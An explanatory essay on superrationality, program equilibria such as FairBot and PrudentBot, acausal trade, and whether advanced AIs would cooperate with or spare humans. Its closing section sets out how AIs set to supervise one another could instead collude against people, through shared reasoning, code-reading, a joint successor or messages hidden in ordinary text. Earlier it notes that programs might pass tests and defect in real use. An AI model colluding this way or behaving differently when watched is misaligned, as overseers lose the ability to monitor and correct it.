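Hofstadter's reasoning applies to symmetric games. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) defines these as games where all players have the same options and rearranging the players doesn't change the payoffs. A Hofstadter equilibrium is the best of the outcomes where everyone makes the same choice. In *Superrational types* (2018), Tohmé and Viglizzo show that suitable assumptions about the players' beliefs can support the same solution.

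Two civilizations would rarely be in a symmetric game. Suppose one has 100 units of a resource and the other has 10, and that anything either gives away doubles in value for the recipient. "Doing the same" could mean that each gives 5 units, which leaves them with 105 and 15, or that each gives half of what it has, which leaves them with 60 and 105. The richer civilization would gain from the first rule and lose from the second. The first rule has both give the same amount and the second has both give the same fraction, and the instruction to choose as if the other will choose the same doesn't determine which rule to follow.

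*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) tries to extend superrationality to non-symmetric games by assuming that the players predict one another perfectly. The players then don't need to be in the same position, but perfect prediction is a demanding requirement. Agents able to read one another's programs might come closer to meeting it than people can.

Even in a symmetric game, a player may need to know how many others there are. In Hofstadter's lottery, the right number of sides for the die depended on how many readers would think seriously about it, which he guessed was 10,000. If that many had taken part but each had assumed a million participants, they would have rolled dice with about 667,000 sides, and there would have been a 98.5 per cent chance that nobody entered. If each had assumed only 1,000 participants, about fifteen would have entered and the prize would have been roughly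 $70,000. Agents who wanted to share a task with the whole of Stevens's supercooperation cluster would have to estimate its size from much less evidence than a magazine's circulation provides.

### What people do when the other's move is unknown

People sometimes cooperate more when they don't know what the other player has done. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had people play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Three per cent cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know.

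Many players would defect if they knew the other player had cooperated, and also if they knew the other had defected, but cooperated when they didn't know. This conflicts with the sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would choose an option whether or not something is true should also choose it without knowing. Ordinary goodwill doesn't easily explain the result, since people who want to return a kindness should cooperate most when they know the other player has cooperated.

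An evidential reasoner might behave like this. While she doesn't know the other's move, her own choice is evidence about it. Once she knows it, her choice is no longer evidence, and she should defect. Shafir and Tversky instead attribute the results to people not thinking through each possibility. Their paper *The disjunction effect in choice under uncertainty* (1992) suggests that people who don't know which case they are in may lack a clear reason to pick the option they would choose in either case. People followed the principle once they became aware of their preference in each case.

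That last finding favours Shafir and Tversky's explanation, at least if it carries over to the prisoner's dilemma. An evidential reasoner already accepts that she would defect if she knew the other's move, so reminding her of this shouldn't change her choice. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked players what they believed others would do, instead of telling them, and still found the effect. A player who only guesses the other's move hasn't learned it, so her own choice could still be evidence about it. Croson also found the effect in a non-symmetric version and in a game that wasn't a dilemma, where Hofstadter's argument doesn't straightforwardly apply. Some players may have expected the other to do as they did, but most of the pattern probably has another cause. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 63 per cent defected even when they didn't know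 the other's move.

### How superrationality differs from a focal point

A player who expects others to choose a focal point has an ordinary causal reason to choose it too. If A expects B to go to Luigi's, she does best to go there too, and hearing that he has already arrived strengthens her reason. But in a prisoner's dilemma, once A hears that B has already cooperated, she no longer has an evidential reason to cooperate and can gain 2 by defecting. Superrational cooperation therefore relies on a connection between the players' reasoning that can break when one player knows the other's move for certain.

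Superrationality is also least useful for choosing between equally good options, where focal points help most. A and B are equally happy meeting at Luigi's or Fabio's, so comparing the outcomes in which they do the same thing produces a tie. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* sets this problem aside by assuming that games have no ties. Using the same lottery doesn't help either, because A and B would toss separate coins and could end up at different restaurants. Two superrational civilizations could have the same trouble if they had several equally good ways to cooperate.

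## Agents that can read or predict one another

Hofstadter's players had to assume that the others reasoned as they did, but an agent that can inspect or predict the other player doesn't need to. Suppose B cooperates only when he predicts that A will, and his prediction is right with probability p whether she cooperates or defects. As in the evidential argument, A should cooperate if p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A causal decision theorist can agree here if someone chooses A's way of deciding before B examines it, because that choice then causes B's response.

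### Programs that compare code

In the extreme case, each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other's source code before it cooperates or defects. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

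J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described the simplest cooperative program in the 1980s. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Game theorists now call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is stable even in a single round between selfish strangers.

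But the two programs must match character for character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, which the computer ignores. The program with the comment behaves exactly like the one without it, but the two defect against each other. Civilizations that wrote their programs separately would almost never write identical code. A program could include a list of other programs to cooperate with, but its programmer would have to think of them all beforehand.

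### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program could instead run its opponent's program to see what it does, but if both do this, each runs the other endlessly and neither finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by having programs look for proofs. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its axioms prove only true statements.

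Two FairBots might seem bound to wait on each other, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. They in fact cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any system of axioms that includes the standard ones for arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

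1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Then there is also a proof that each FairBot cooperates.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and would cooperate.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the two programs' code, and the axioms can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove S.
5. Both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

The fourth step looks circular, but Löb's theorem has a short proof. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these it can prove S. By the theorem's assumption, S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true, which is exactly what L states. The system has therefore proved L, and S follows.

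Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, or even use somewhat different axioms. A real program can only search for proofs up to a certain length, but two FairBots still cooperate if that limit is large enough.

Logic itself does not favour cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The paper shows that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two such programs also swaps what they do. Since two FairBots cooperate with each other, two of their mirror images must defect. When a mirror image meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, FairBot defects and gets 5, while the mirror image cooperates and gets 0. An agent's behaviour can therefore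 depend on which action it requires a proof for, and two agents that are equally good at logic could make that choice differently.

Proofs also become impractical if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network, whose behaviour may be impossible to derive from its code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a version of FairBot that returns to running the opponent's program. To stop the endless regress, it cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates outright, after about twenty runs on average, and all the others copy it. A program that always defected would exploit this FairBot 5 per cent of the time, but its average payoff would be only 1.2.

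With three players, each run would have to start runs of the other two programs, and the number of runs would grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. Without a shared sequence, programs that work by running one another can't sustain every outcome that programs that compare code can. Stevens's supercooperation cluster would have far more than three members, and they would have no obvious source of shared random numbers before they met.

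### How the programs fare against one another

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, but FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass it.

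The second proof needs an extra axiom, which says that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To show that no such proof exists, PrudentBot needs the axioms of arithmetic to be consistent, since contradictory axioms would prove everything. Those axioms can't prove their own consistency, so PrudentBot assumes it for this test.

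With the usual payoffs, the program in each row gets the following against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If each program met all five equally often, PrudentBot would average 2.6, FairBot and CliqueBot 2.2, DefectBot 1.8 and CooperateBot 1.2. PrudentBot's whole advantage over FairBot comes from exploiting CooperateBot.

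Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it won't, so it is in effect cooperating unconditionally. She could cooperate in return by infecting her friends, but nobody thinks she should. The example works because a virus can't predict her or respond to what she would do. But PrudentBot would also defect against a harmless civilization that was kind to everyone. A group of PrudentBots would cooperate reliably with one another, but it is hard to see them as the benevolent cluster that Stevens describes.

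No program does best against every opponent. TrollBot, another of Barasz and colleagues' examples, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such a program to arise naturally, but some students in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment paid to fine generous contributors, which suggests that strange punishers can arise naturally.

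### Seeing only how alike two agents are

Agents can sometimes cooperate with much less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the players might learn that the same software produced them both.

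One of the paper's examples uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference between the two thresholds is no higher than their own. The measured difference is the actual difference plus a random error between 0 and 1, which differs for each player.

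If both choose a threshold of 1, the measured difference never exceeds it and they always cooperate. Suppose A lowers her threshold to 0.9. The true difference is now 0.1, so each of them measures a difference between 0.1 and 1.1. A defects 20 per cent of the time, and B, whose threshold is still 1, defects 10 per cent of the time. Her own defections gain her 0.2 on average, but B's lose her 0.3. Lowering her threshold also makes her less similar to B, so he defects more often too.

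The players could also both choose 0.4, which gives them 1.8 each, or both choose 0 and always defect, and these are equilibria too. A freely designed measure of difference can even support very unequal outcomes. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in symmetric games of this kind, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, provided that the measure treats both players alike, registers copies as most similar and meets a further technical condition. This is because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. The result would settle how to divide the gains between equals, but a civilization with a tenth of its neighbour's resources couldn't use the same argument, because the game between them wouldn't be symmetric.

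Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complicated game, where full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection gave each −5. In all 26 runs with randomly initialized networks that took turns adapting to each other, the networks generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random policies. The networks then settled into partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

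The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, but lost some of this cooperation as they adapted to each other. Without that first stage, they had no incentive to start cooperating, because cooperating with similar players benefits a player only if the other player already does the same. Agents that only look for the best response to each other would probably miss this kind of cooperation, even though it is stable once reached. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that similarity signals can also induce cooperation between language models.

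### Inferring motives from behaviour

People can't read one another's code, but they can often infer what someone is like from what they do. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós et al., 2025) introduces an agent that does this, called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff in full and each other player's payoff in proportion to the probability it assigns to that player being a Bayesian Reciprocator too.

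Suppose a Reciprocator can give up 1 to provide another player with 3. It starts out 50 per cent confident that the other player is also a Reciprocator, and assigns 25 per cent each to a selfish player and an unconditional altruist. It therefore values the gift at 1.5 and gives. If the other player then keeps everything when a Reciprocator would have given, the first player's confidence falls by an amount that depends on how often players act by mistake. If players take the wrong action 5 per cent of the time, its confidence drops to about 9 per cent and it stops giving. If they do so 30 per cent of the time, its confidence drops only to 37.5 per cent. It then values the gift at 1.125, which is still more than the 1 it gives up, so it keeps giving.

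The Reciprocator also considers what the other player believes. A player that refuses to help after being refused help may be selfish, or may be a Reciprocator that thinks its partner is selfish. Tit for tat would respond to both the same way.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put these agents into simulated evolution, where players tend to copy whoever is earning more. In one set of simulations, every interaction had different payoffs and options. The Reciprocators outnumbered selfish players and unconditional altruists when pairs met at least three times, but selfish players won when pairs met less often. With nine meetings, the Reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30 per cent of actions were mistakes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also beat tit for tat and several other well-known strategies in most of the conditions tested. The earlier cooperative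 strategies failed when the error rate exceeded 10 per cent, while the Reciprocators could still win at 20 or 30 per cent.

Reciprocators could even establish cooperation between players who met only once, if others could watch. In these simulations, when everyone saw everything, they tolerated mistaken actions more than 20 per cent of the time. But selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of actions. Each Reciprocator assumes that other observers saw what it saw, so when two see different things, one may punish a player whom the other considers innocent. Civilizations that watched one another from a great distance would be especially likely to have this problem.

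The design also gives the Reciprocator an advantage that real agents couldn't count on. Its initial list of player types includes every type in the simulation, and it always starts by giving its own type a probability of one half. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the exact starting probability made little difference, but an agent that met a type missing from its list could badly misjudge it. The researchers also argue that nobody can fake being a Reciprocator without behaving like one. That protects against cheats who defect early, but a patient cheat could avoid detection by behaving like a Reciprocator while the stakes were small, then defect when they became large.

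Simpler agents may be able to cooperate without this much understanding of others. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations in which cooperative communities outcompeted selfish strategies simply because individuals could respond differently to different partners. Still, the Reciprocator's success shows that understanding others can help cooperation survive under more conditions.

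### The folk theorem for programs

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, much like the one for repeated games. Players who submit programs can sustain any combination of payoffs they could produce by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomizing, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others worked against them.

The unequal bargain between Alice and Bob is an example. Alice demands that Bob submit a program that cooperates with hers and defects against any other. Her own program cooperates with probability 2/3 if Bob's is exactly the one she demands, and otherwise defects. If Bob complies, Alice averages 3⅔ and Bob 2. If either switched to a different program, the other's program would defect, and the one who switched would get at most 1. They therefore reach in a single round the same exploitative outcome that threats could sustain in a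 repeated game.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 from DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this holds no matter how much the programs can see. In their simulations, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much evolution selected. This is good evidence that transparency helps, at least among the programs they simulated, but transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation.

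Mutual defection is a weak equilibrium, though. A player who expects to meet DefectBot loses nothing by submitting FairBot, which also gets 1, and gets 3 if the opponent submits FairBot too. Offering to cooperate is therefore safer than hunting the stag in a stag hunt. If the only stable outcomes were equal cooperation and mutual defection, intelligent agents might well converge on cooperation.

The unequal equilibria are harder to rule out. If Alice submits her demanding program and Bob submits FairBot, both defect and get 1, although both were willing to cooperate on some terms. They can see from each other's code that they disagree, but this doesn't settle who should give way. Reading code may even encourage a commitment race, in which each tries to fix its demands before the other. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining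 problems without showing how to solve them. They answer "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

### When the code is false or hard to read

All of this depends on each agent running the program it shows. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, transparency does not change the stable outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent could show FairBot's code, run DefectBot and get a payoff of 5. An opponent who foresaw this would ignore the code, and both would defect.

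Testing a program doesn't fully solve this, because the program could cooperate in every test and defect when it detected that the situation was real. A civilization that received another's source code by radio would have even less evidence, because it could prove that the code was fair without learning whether the senders ran it.

Even honest agents may be unable to understand each other. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs like FairBot whose behaviour is progressively harder to prove things about. FairBot and PrudentBot fail to reach mutual cooperation with programs far enough along the series. A weaker agent could face the same difficulty with a much more intelligent one that sincerely wanted to cooperate. The stronger agent could offer a program simple enough for the weaker one to check, but the weaker one would still have to trust that the stronger one was actually running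 it.

Better prediction also doesn't always favour the better predictor. In the evolutionary simulations in *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), agents that were better at modelling others couldn't fully exploit agents that were worse at it, and cooperation favoured less sophisticated agents. This conflicts with Stevens's expectation that agents will cooperate more as they understand others better.

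Some current AI systems can already read simple programs well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84 per cent with nearly every name in the code scrambled. Both figures are above the 71 per cent that made cooperation worthwhile in the earlier example. However, the people who wrote these programs weren't trying to hide how the programs behaved.

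In another experiment, language models wrote programs to play against each other and could study the opponent's previous program before writing each new one. Models told to use deception where it helped didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. The programs were short enough to inspect, so this is weak evidence about agents whose workings nobody can understand.

Whether an agent gains by being hard to read depends on whom it meets. FairBot defects against anything it can't understand, so an unreadable agent gets 1 instead of 3. A more trusting version of FairBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other agent will defect, so an unreadable defector gets 5. Secrecy can also help an agent bargain. If Alice can make Bob a single offer from 100 units and reads in his code that he would accept 1, she will offer 1. If she can't read his code and thinks he would probably refuse anything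 below 40, she may offer 40. Two agents might therefore want to show each other that they will cooperate while hiding the worst terms they would accept, which they can't do if their code reveals everything.

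## Cooperating with agents never met, and with weaker ones

Programs can compare code only if someone gives it to them. Stevens's supercooperation cluster may include civilizations in other universes, which can't send their code or observe what anyone else does. An agent that wants to cooperate with them can rely only on its own reasoning and what that suggests about theirs.

### Cooperation across a large universe

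In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) extends superrationality to agents like these. He starts with a variant of Hofstadter's trial. Twenty people who know that they think alike each send in a C or a D. A C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a D gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all send C and $5 if all send D, but D is better for each player whatever the others do. An evidential reasoner should still send C if doing so makes her expect more than 2.5 additional C's from the others, which means raising her estimate of each one's chance of sending C by more than about 13 percentage points.

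Oesterheld thinks this reasoning rarely matters on Earth, because we usually have better evidence of what other people will do than our own choices, but we have no such evidence about the inhabitants of distant galaxies. He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it is left. She could reduce it a little more, which is worth 1 to her, or build a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who also care about art and science. One of those agents lives where art is plentiful and much suffering is neglected, and could relieve that suffering by giving up just as little. If each helps the other's cause, each gives up 1 and gains 100.

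Suppose the first agent's decision to help raises the second's chance of helping by a tenth of a percentage point. She then gives up 1 and expects to gain 0.1, so she shouldn't help. Now suppose that a million other agents share her values, a million share the second agent's, and her choice is the same slight evidence about each of them. If she helps, she should expect about 1,000 more agents on each side to help. By her values, the total loss is then about 1,001 and the total gain about 100,000.

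This is why the argument needs a large universe. A weak link between agents reduces the gains and most of the losses in the same proportion. The exception is her own sacrifice, which is certain but hardly counts among millions. If her choice is no evidence at all about distant minds, though, it doesn't matter how many of them there are.

An agent can have reason to help others who can't repay her. Suppose A can benefit only B's values, B only C's, and C only A's. If they reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A. Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should benefit even those who can do nothing for them. But if C could help nobody, A would gain nothing from their reasoning alike and would need another reason to help B, such as not knowing her place in the chain.

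A might also be tempted to let the others help and then keep her own resources. *Acausal Trade* argues that an intelligent enough partner would predict this and so not help. In Oesterheld's version, no one needs to predict A in particular, because her decision to cheat is evidence that agents like her cheat too.

### What the argument assumes

Oesterheld uses "multiverse" loosely, for any universe large enough to contain many agents, including one that goes on forever. The assumption that we live in such a universe is his least unusual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that if a universe is flat or open, much the same everywhere and simply connected, it is infinite and would contain infinitely many civilizations.

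The assumption about decision theory is more contentious. Someone who judges actions only by what they cause has no reason to help an unreachable civilization unless she already cares about it. Even an evidential reasoner needs unusual partners, who think as she does about cooperation but want different things, because agents who want the same things have nothing to trade.

Her partners must also care about what happens in her part of the universe, since otherwise nothing she does there can benefit them. *Acausal Trade* points out that people already care about strangers in faraway countries and even about the suffering of people who died long ago. But many possible minds might care only about their own surroundings, in which case nothing a distant agent does can benefit them.

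Finally, she has to know what they want. Oesterheld thinks that the study of biological and cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence of this. Weak evidence may be enough if a wrong guess does no harm, because a one in ten chance of choosing a gift worth 100 is still worth 10 on average. When wrong guesses do harm, she needs stronger evidence. For example, if 60 per cent of distant agents would value her gift at 100 and the other 40 per cent would count it as a loss of 150, the average benefit would be zero.

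Oesterheld's practical advice is correspondingly cautious. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also recommends making sure that our descendants cooperate in this way, since they should be better at working out what others want.

### Shared norms instead of separate deals

In an essay on acausal normalcy, Critch argues that advanced civilizations would spend little time on individual bargains. Critch also thinks that two civilizations would need far less computation to prove things about each other, as FairBot does, than to simulate each other until they settle on a deal, as in the usual story.

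Critch also thinks one-to-one deals are inefficient. A thousand civilizations would need 499,500 agreements to cover every pair. Each could instead work out what civilizations in general value or won't tolerate, and act on that. He thinks civilizations also help decide the norms, for instance by refusing to trade with those who behave in certain ways.

He expects the most likely norms to concern boundaries, such as not entering someone's home or visiting their planet without consent. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this kind of reasoning all along, by asking what beings who reflect on how to behave would conclude.

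Norms of this kind require much less knowledge than Oesterheld's gifts do. A civilization can leave a stranger alone without knowing whether the stranger prefers art or paperclips. Still, Critch points out that humans often treat one another badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms.

### Older brothers and stronger strangers

Another argument for restraint doesn't need evidential reasoning. In Ryo's version, outlined earlier, the strong should spare the weak because they may one day meet someone stronger. Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017) uses the same idea. A newly built superintelligence wakes more than two billion years ago and calculates that it is almost certainly not the first. Any older rival would have an overwhelming advantage, so the new superintelligence models the oldest one to negotiate a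 surrender.

The model replies that it is frightened too, and that the oldest superintelligence couldn't have known it was the oldest when it woke, and made the same calculation. The model gives the example of two civilizations a thousand light years apart. If one builds a superintelligence, the other may have done so centuries earlier, and the news wouldn't have arrived yet. Since neither superintelligence knows which is stronger, both should agree that the stronger will spare the weaker.

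Whether agents gain from this agreement depends on how they value territory. Suppose two agents contest 100 units, each is equally likely to be the stronger, and the agreement requires the stronger to leave the weaker 10 units. Without the agreement, the stronger takes everything, so each expects 50 units. With it, each gets either 90 or 10, which also averages 50. An agent that values every unit equally therefore gains nothing, as one reader of the story pointed out. But if value grows with the square root of territory, the agreement raises each agent's expected value from 5 to about 6.3. Even an agent that values every unit equally should accept the agreement if a war would otherwise destroy some of the territory.

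Bostrom observes that human values are like the second kind, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be indifferent between the two options.

In the story, the older superintelligence also demands protection for civilizations that haven't built a superintelligence yet. It threatens to destroy any rival that wouldn't have spared its own creators. The younger one objects that nonexistent beings have no leverage, and several readers agreed. An agent deciding whether to destroy a primitive civilization already exists, so its decision can't prevent the agent's own creation. One reader suggested that such an agent should make peace with existing superintelligences and conquer everyone else before they produce more competitors. The reader also noted that carrying out the threat could be dangerous,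 because a rival that had spent ages conquering might be stronger than the older one.

### Choosing as if you didn't know you were strong

The agreement is most fragile once an agent learns that it is the stronger party. Alexander's half-joking April Fools' Day essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) tries to address this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000,000, but only if you would have paid $5 had it landed heads. It has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the $5.

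Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth about $500,000 on average, but once the coin lands heads, paying just loses you $5. An agent that pays anyway is following the policy it would have chosen before it knew the result. Alexander compares this to a rich person who gives to a poor one because their positions might have been reversed. He admits that the comparison ignores complications such as whether the poor person can really predict the rich one, and whether either decided before knowing who was rich.

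He then imagines superintelligences across many universes replacing their separate values with a weighted average. In what he calls a values handshake, two rival AIs with 60 and 40 per cent chances of winning a war would agree to pursue a 60–40 mixture of their aims. If members of the pact also chose as though they didn't yet know their own strength, they might give weaker members more weight than their chances of winning would. Alexander suggests that even mortals could have provisional membership by doing what the pact's members would want, which is close to Stevens's idea of acting as a member now.

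It is hard to know how much an agent should disregard about itself. A superintelligence that ignored its strength but remembered that it wanted paperclips would have reason to protect only the interests of possible paperclip makers. It would have reason to protect everyone's interests only if it ignored its own values too, and it isn't clear why it should go that far, or why it should stop there. An agent that had never committed to such a policy while it was uncertain might see no reason to adopt one after it had won.

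Bostrom raises the same problem in his discussion of the cosmic host, his name for the beings whose preferences or agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might be galactic civilizations, gods, or programmers running a simulation that contains us. He thinks such a host probably exists and that we would have moral and self-interested reasons to respect its norms. But he adds that some of the self-interested reasons may depend on our uncertainty and weaken as we learn more about our situation.

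The host's norms might not favour the weak either. Bostrom lists several ways to count votes, including one vote per civilization, one per joule of energy, and more votes for the powerful, and thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever seems fairest to us. A norm weighted by power could require small civilizations to make way for large ones. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a response on the EA Forum, argues that the idea depends on assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether their thinking would converge, all of which need better support.

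### How likely the stronger stranger has to be

Suppose an agent would gain 10 by exploiting a weaker one, but would lose 1,000 if a stronger agent later treated it the same way because of what it had done. Restraint is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. The chance may be lower than that, because the agent would have to meet a stronger one, and the stronger agent would have to find out about the exploitation and care about it.

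If the chance of meeting a stronger agent is 20 per cent and that agent would learn the truth half the time, the chance of meeting one that knows is 10 per cent. The consequences then depend on whether that agent would punish exploitation or, as in the earlier comparison with Pascal's wager, restraint.

| Stronger agents that punish exploitation | Stronger agents that punish restraint | Net value of restraint |
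|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | +10 |
| 20% | 5% | +5 |
| 20% | 15% | −5 |
| 20% | 20% | −10 |
| 5% | 0% | −5 |

An agent that thinks it has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever meeting a stronger one should exploit weaker agents, even if every stronger agent would detect and punish it for doing so. The older brother in Alexander's story could not be that confident when it woke, but it might be after exploring for a billion years.

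Exploitation may also make the agent stronger. If leaving the weak alone made it one percentage point more likely to lose everything to a ruthless rival, restraint would lose it another 10, which wipes out the gain even in the most favourable row. A commenter on Ryo's argument imagines two civilizations with the same starting point. One makes sacrifices to accommodate weaker allies and the other seizes whatever it can, and the commenter can't tell which would win when they met. The commenter therefore doesn't expect every powerful civilization to adopt the rule, but would like humanity to commit to it. Ryo accepts that selfishness might not lose, and says the alliance should concentrate on gaining power before it pursues anything more beautiful.

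Another commenter asks what would enforce an agreement between agents of very different power, and whether humans trade reliably with mosquitoes or buffalo. Real alliances shift and break, and their members often pretend to be weaker or stronger than they are. Ryo answers that agents who help others would earn more power and resources from the alliance, and that members would need good investigators and cryptographic proofs to establish who had done what. These measures would help once the members were in contact, but they do little for a weak civilization that a stronger one finds first, because any reward or penalty comes later and from someone else.

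The first commenter also notes that if intelligent life is rare, a civilization gives up very little by sparing the few others it finds. But it is then also less likely to meet a stronger civilization, so it has less to gain from restraint.

### Having nothing to trade

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, thinks many people misunderstand why sophisticated agents cooperate. He is discussing agents that follow logical decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning wherever anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. Such agents take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with their copies, but Soares objects to the inference that they would therefore be kind to humans.

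He describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which one box contains $1,000,000 and the other $1,000, regardless of what anyone predicts about the agent. An agent that would take one box in the original problem takes both here, because it no longer gains anything by leaving the second box. Likewise, a paperclip maker that cooperates with its equals does so because it ends up with more paperclips. It will leave humans a share only if it expects to gain more paperclips that way.

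Before such an AI exists, the only thing humans can offer it is the decision to switch it on. Suppose an AI that keeps everything gets 100 and one that leaves humans a tenth gets 90. If people always switched on the sharing kind and left more than one in ten of the selfish kind off, an AI that chose its policy with this in mind should share. But if people can't tell the two apart, they are equally likely to switch on either, and sharing only loses the AI 10. People who could reliably read an AI's intentions might not have built a hostile one.

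If humans in other versions of Earth built an AI that does what they want, they could make paperclips there in exchange for a paperclip-making AI here letting humans survive. Trading this way for a large share of each world would achieve little. Humans who control 100 units in half of the worlds could trade away 50 in each, and would then have 50 in all of them, which is the same total. They might also prefer one large civilization to two half-sized ones. And since failed AIs would probably want many different things, the successful humans would have to work out what to offer each of them.

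The trade looks more plausible if the AI has to leave humans only a very small share. If an AI controls a billion units and needs to leave humans only one, the successful humans could offer a fair exchange for a billionth of what they have, and might gladly give that up to save a whole population. For this reason, some critics accept Soares's reasoning about large shares but reject it for small ones. Defenders of his position answer that distant buyers could ask an AI for many other things, and may not care about us in particular. Any such rescue would depend on the rescuers' generosity and competence, and the people rescued would have contributed nothing to the trade.

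### Alliances that leave others out

Some people have proposed controlling several untrustworthy AIs by having each supervise the others, on the theory that AIs with different goals have no reason to protect one another. Opponents reply that the AIs would be more likely to ally against the humans.

One argument that AIs could form an alliance without humans relies on superrationality. Better reasoners should make fewer mistakes, so their reasoning should become more alike, and each AI could treat its own decision to join as evidence about what the others will decide. Humans reason differently and can't predict the AIs, so they would be left out even if no AI disliked them. Similarly, two criminals who know each other well may invent the same alibi without conferring, while a third whom they hardly know tells a different story and gives himself away.

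The AIs might also read one another's code and jointly build a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals, or hide messages in ordinary text. An alliance could form without these methods if the AIs communicated faster with one another than with people. Rival colonial powers have often cooperated against the inhabitants of a territory despite hating each other. A local leader who offers to help one power against the other may meet its envoys once a month, while the two powers talk every day. The rival may therefore make that power a better offer before the leader's next meeting.

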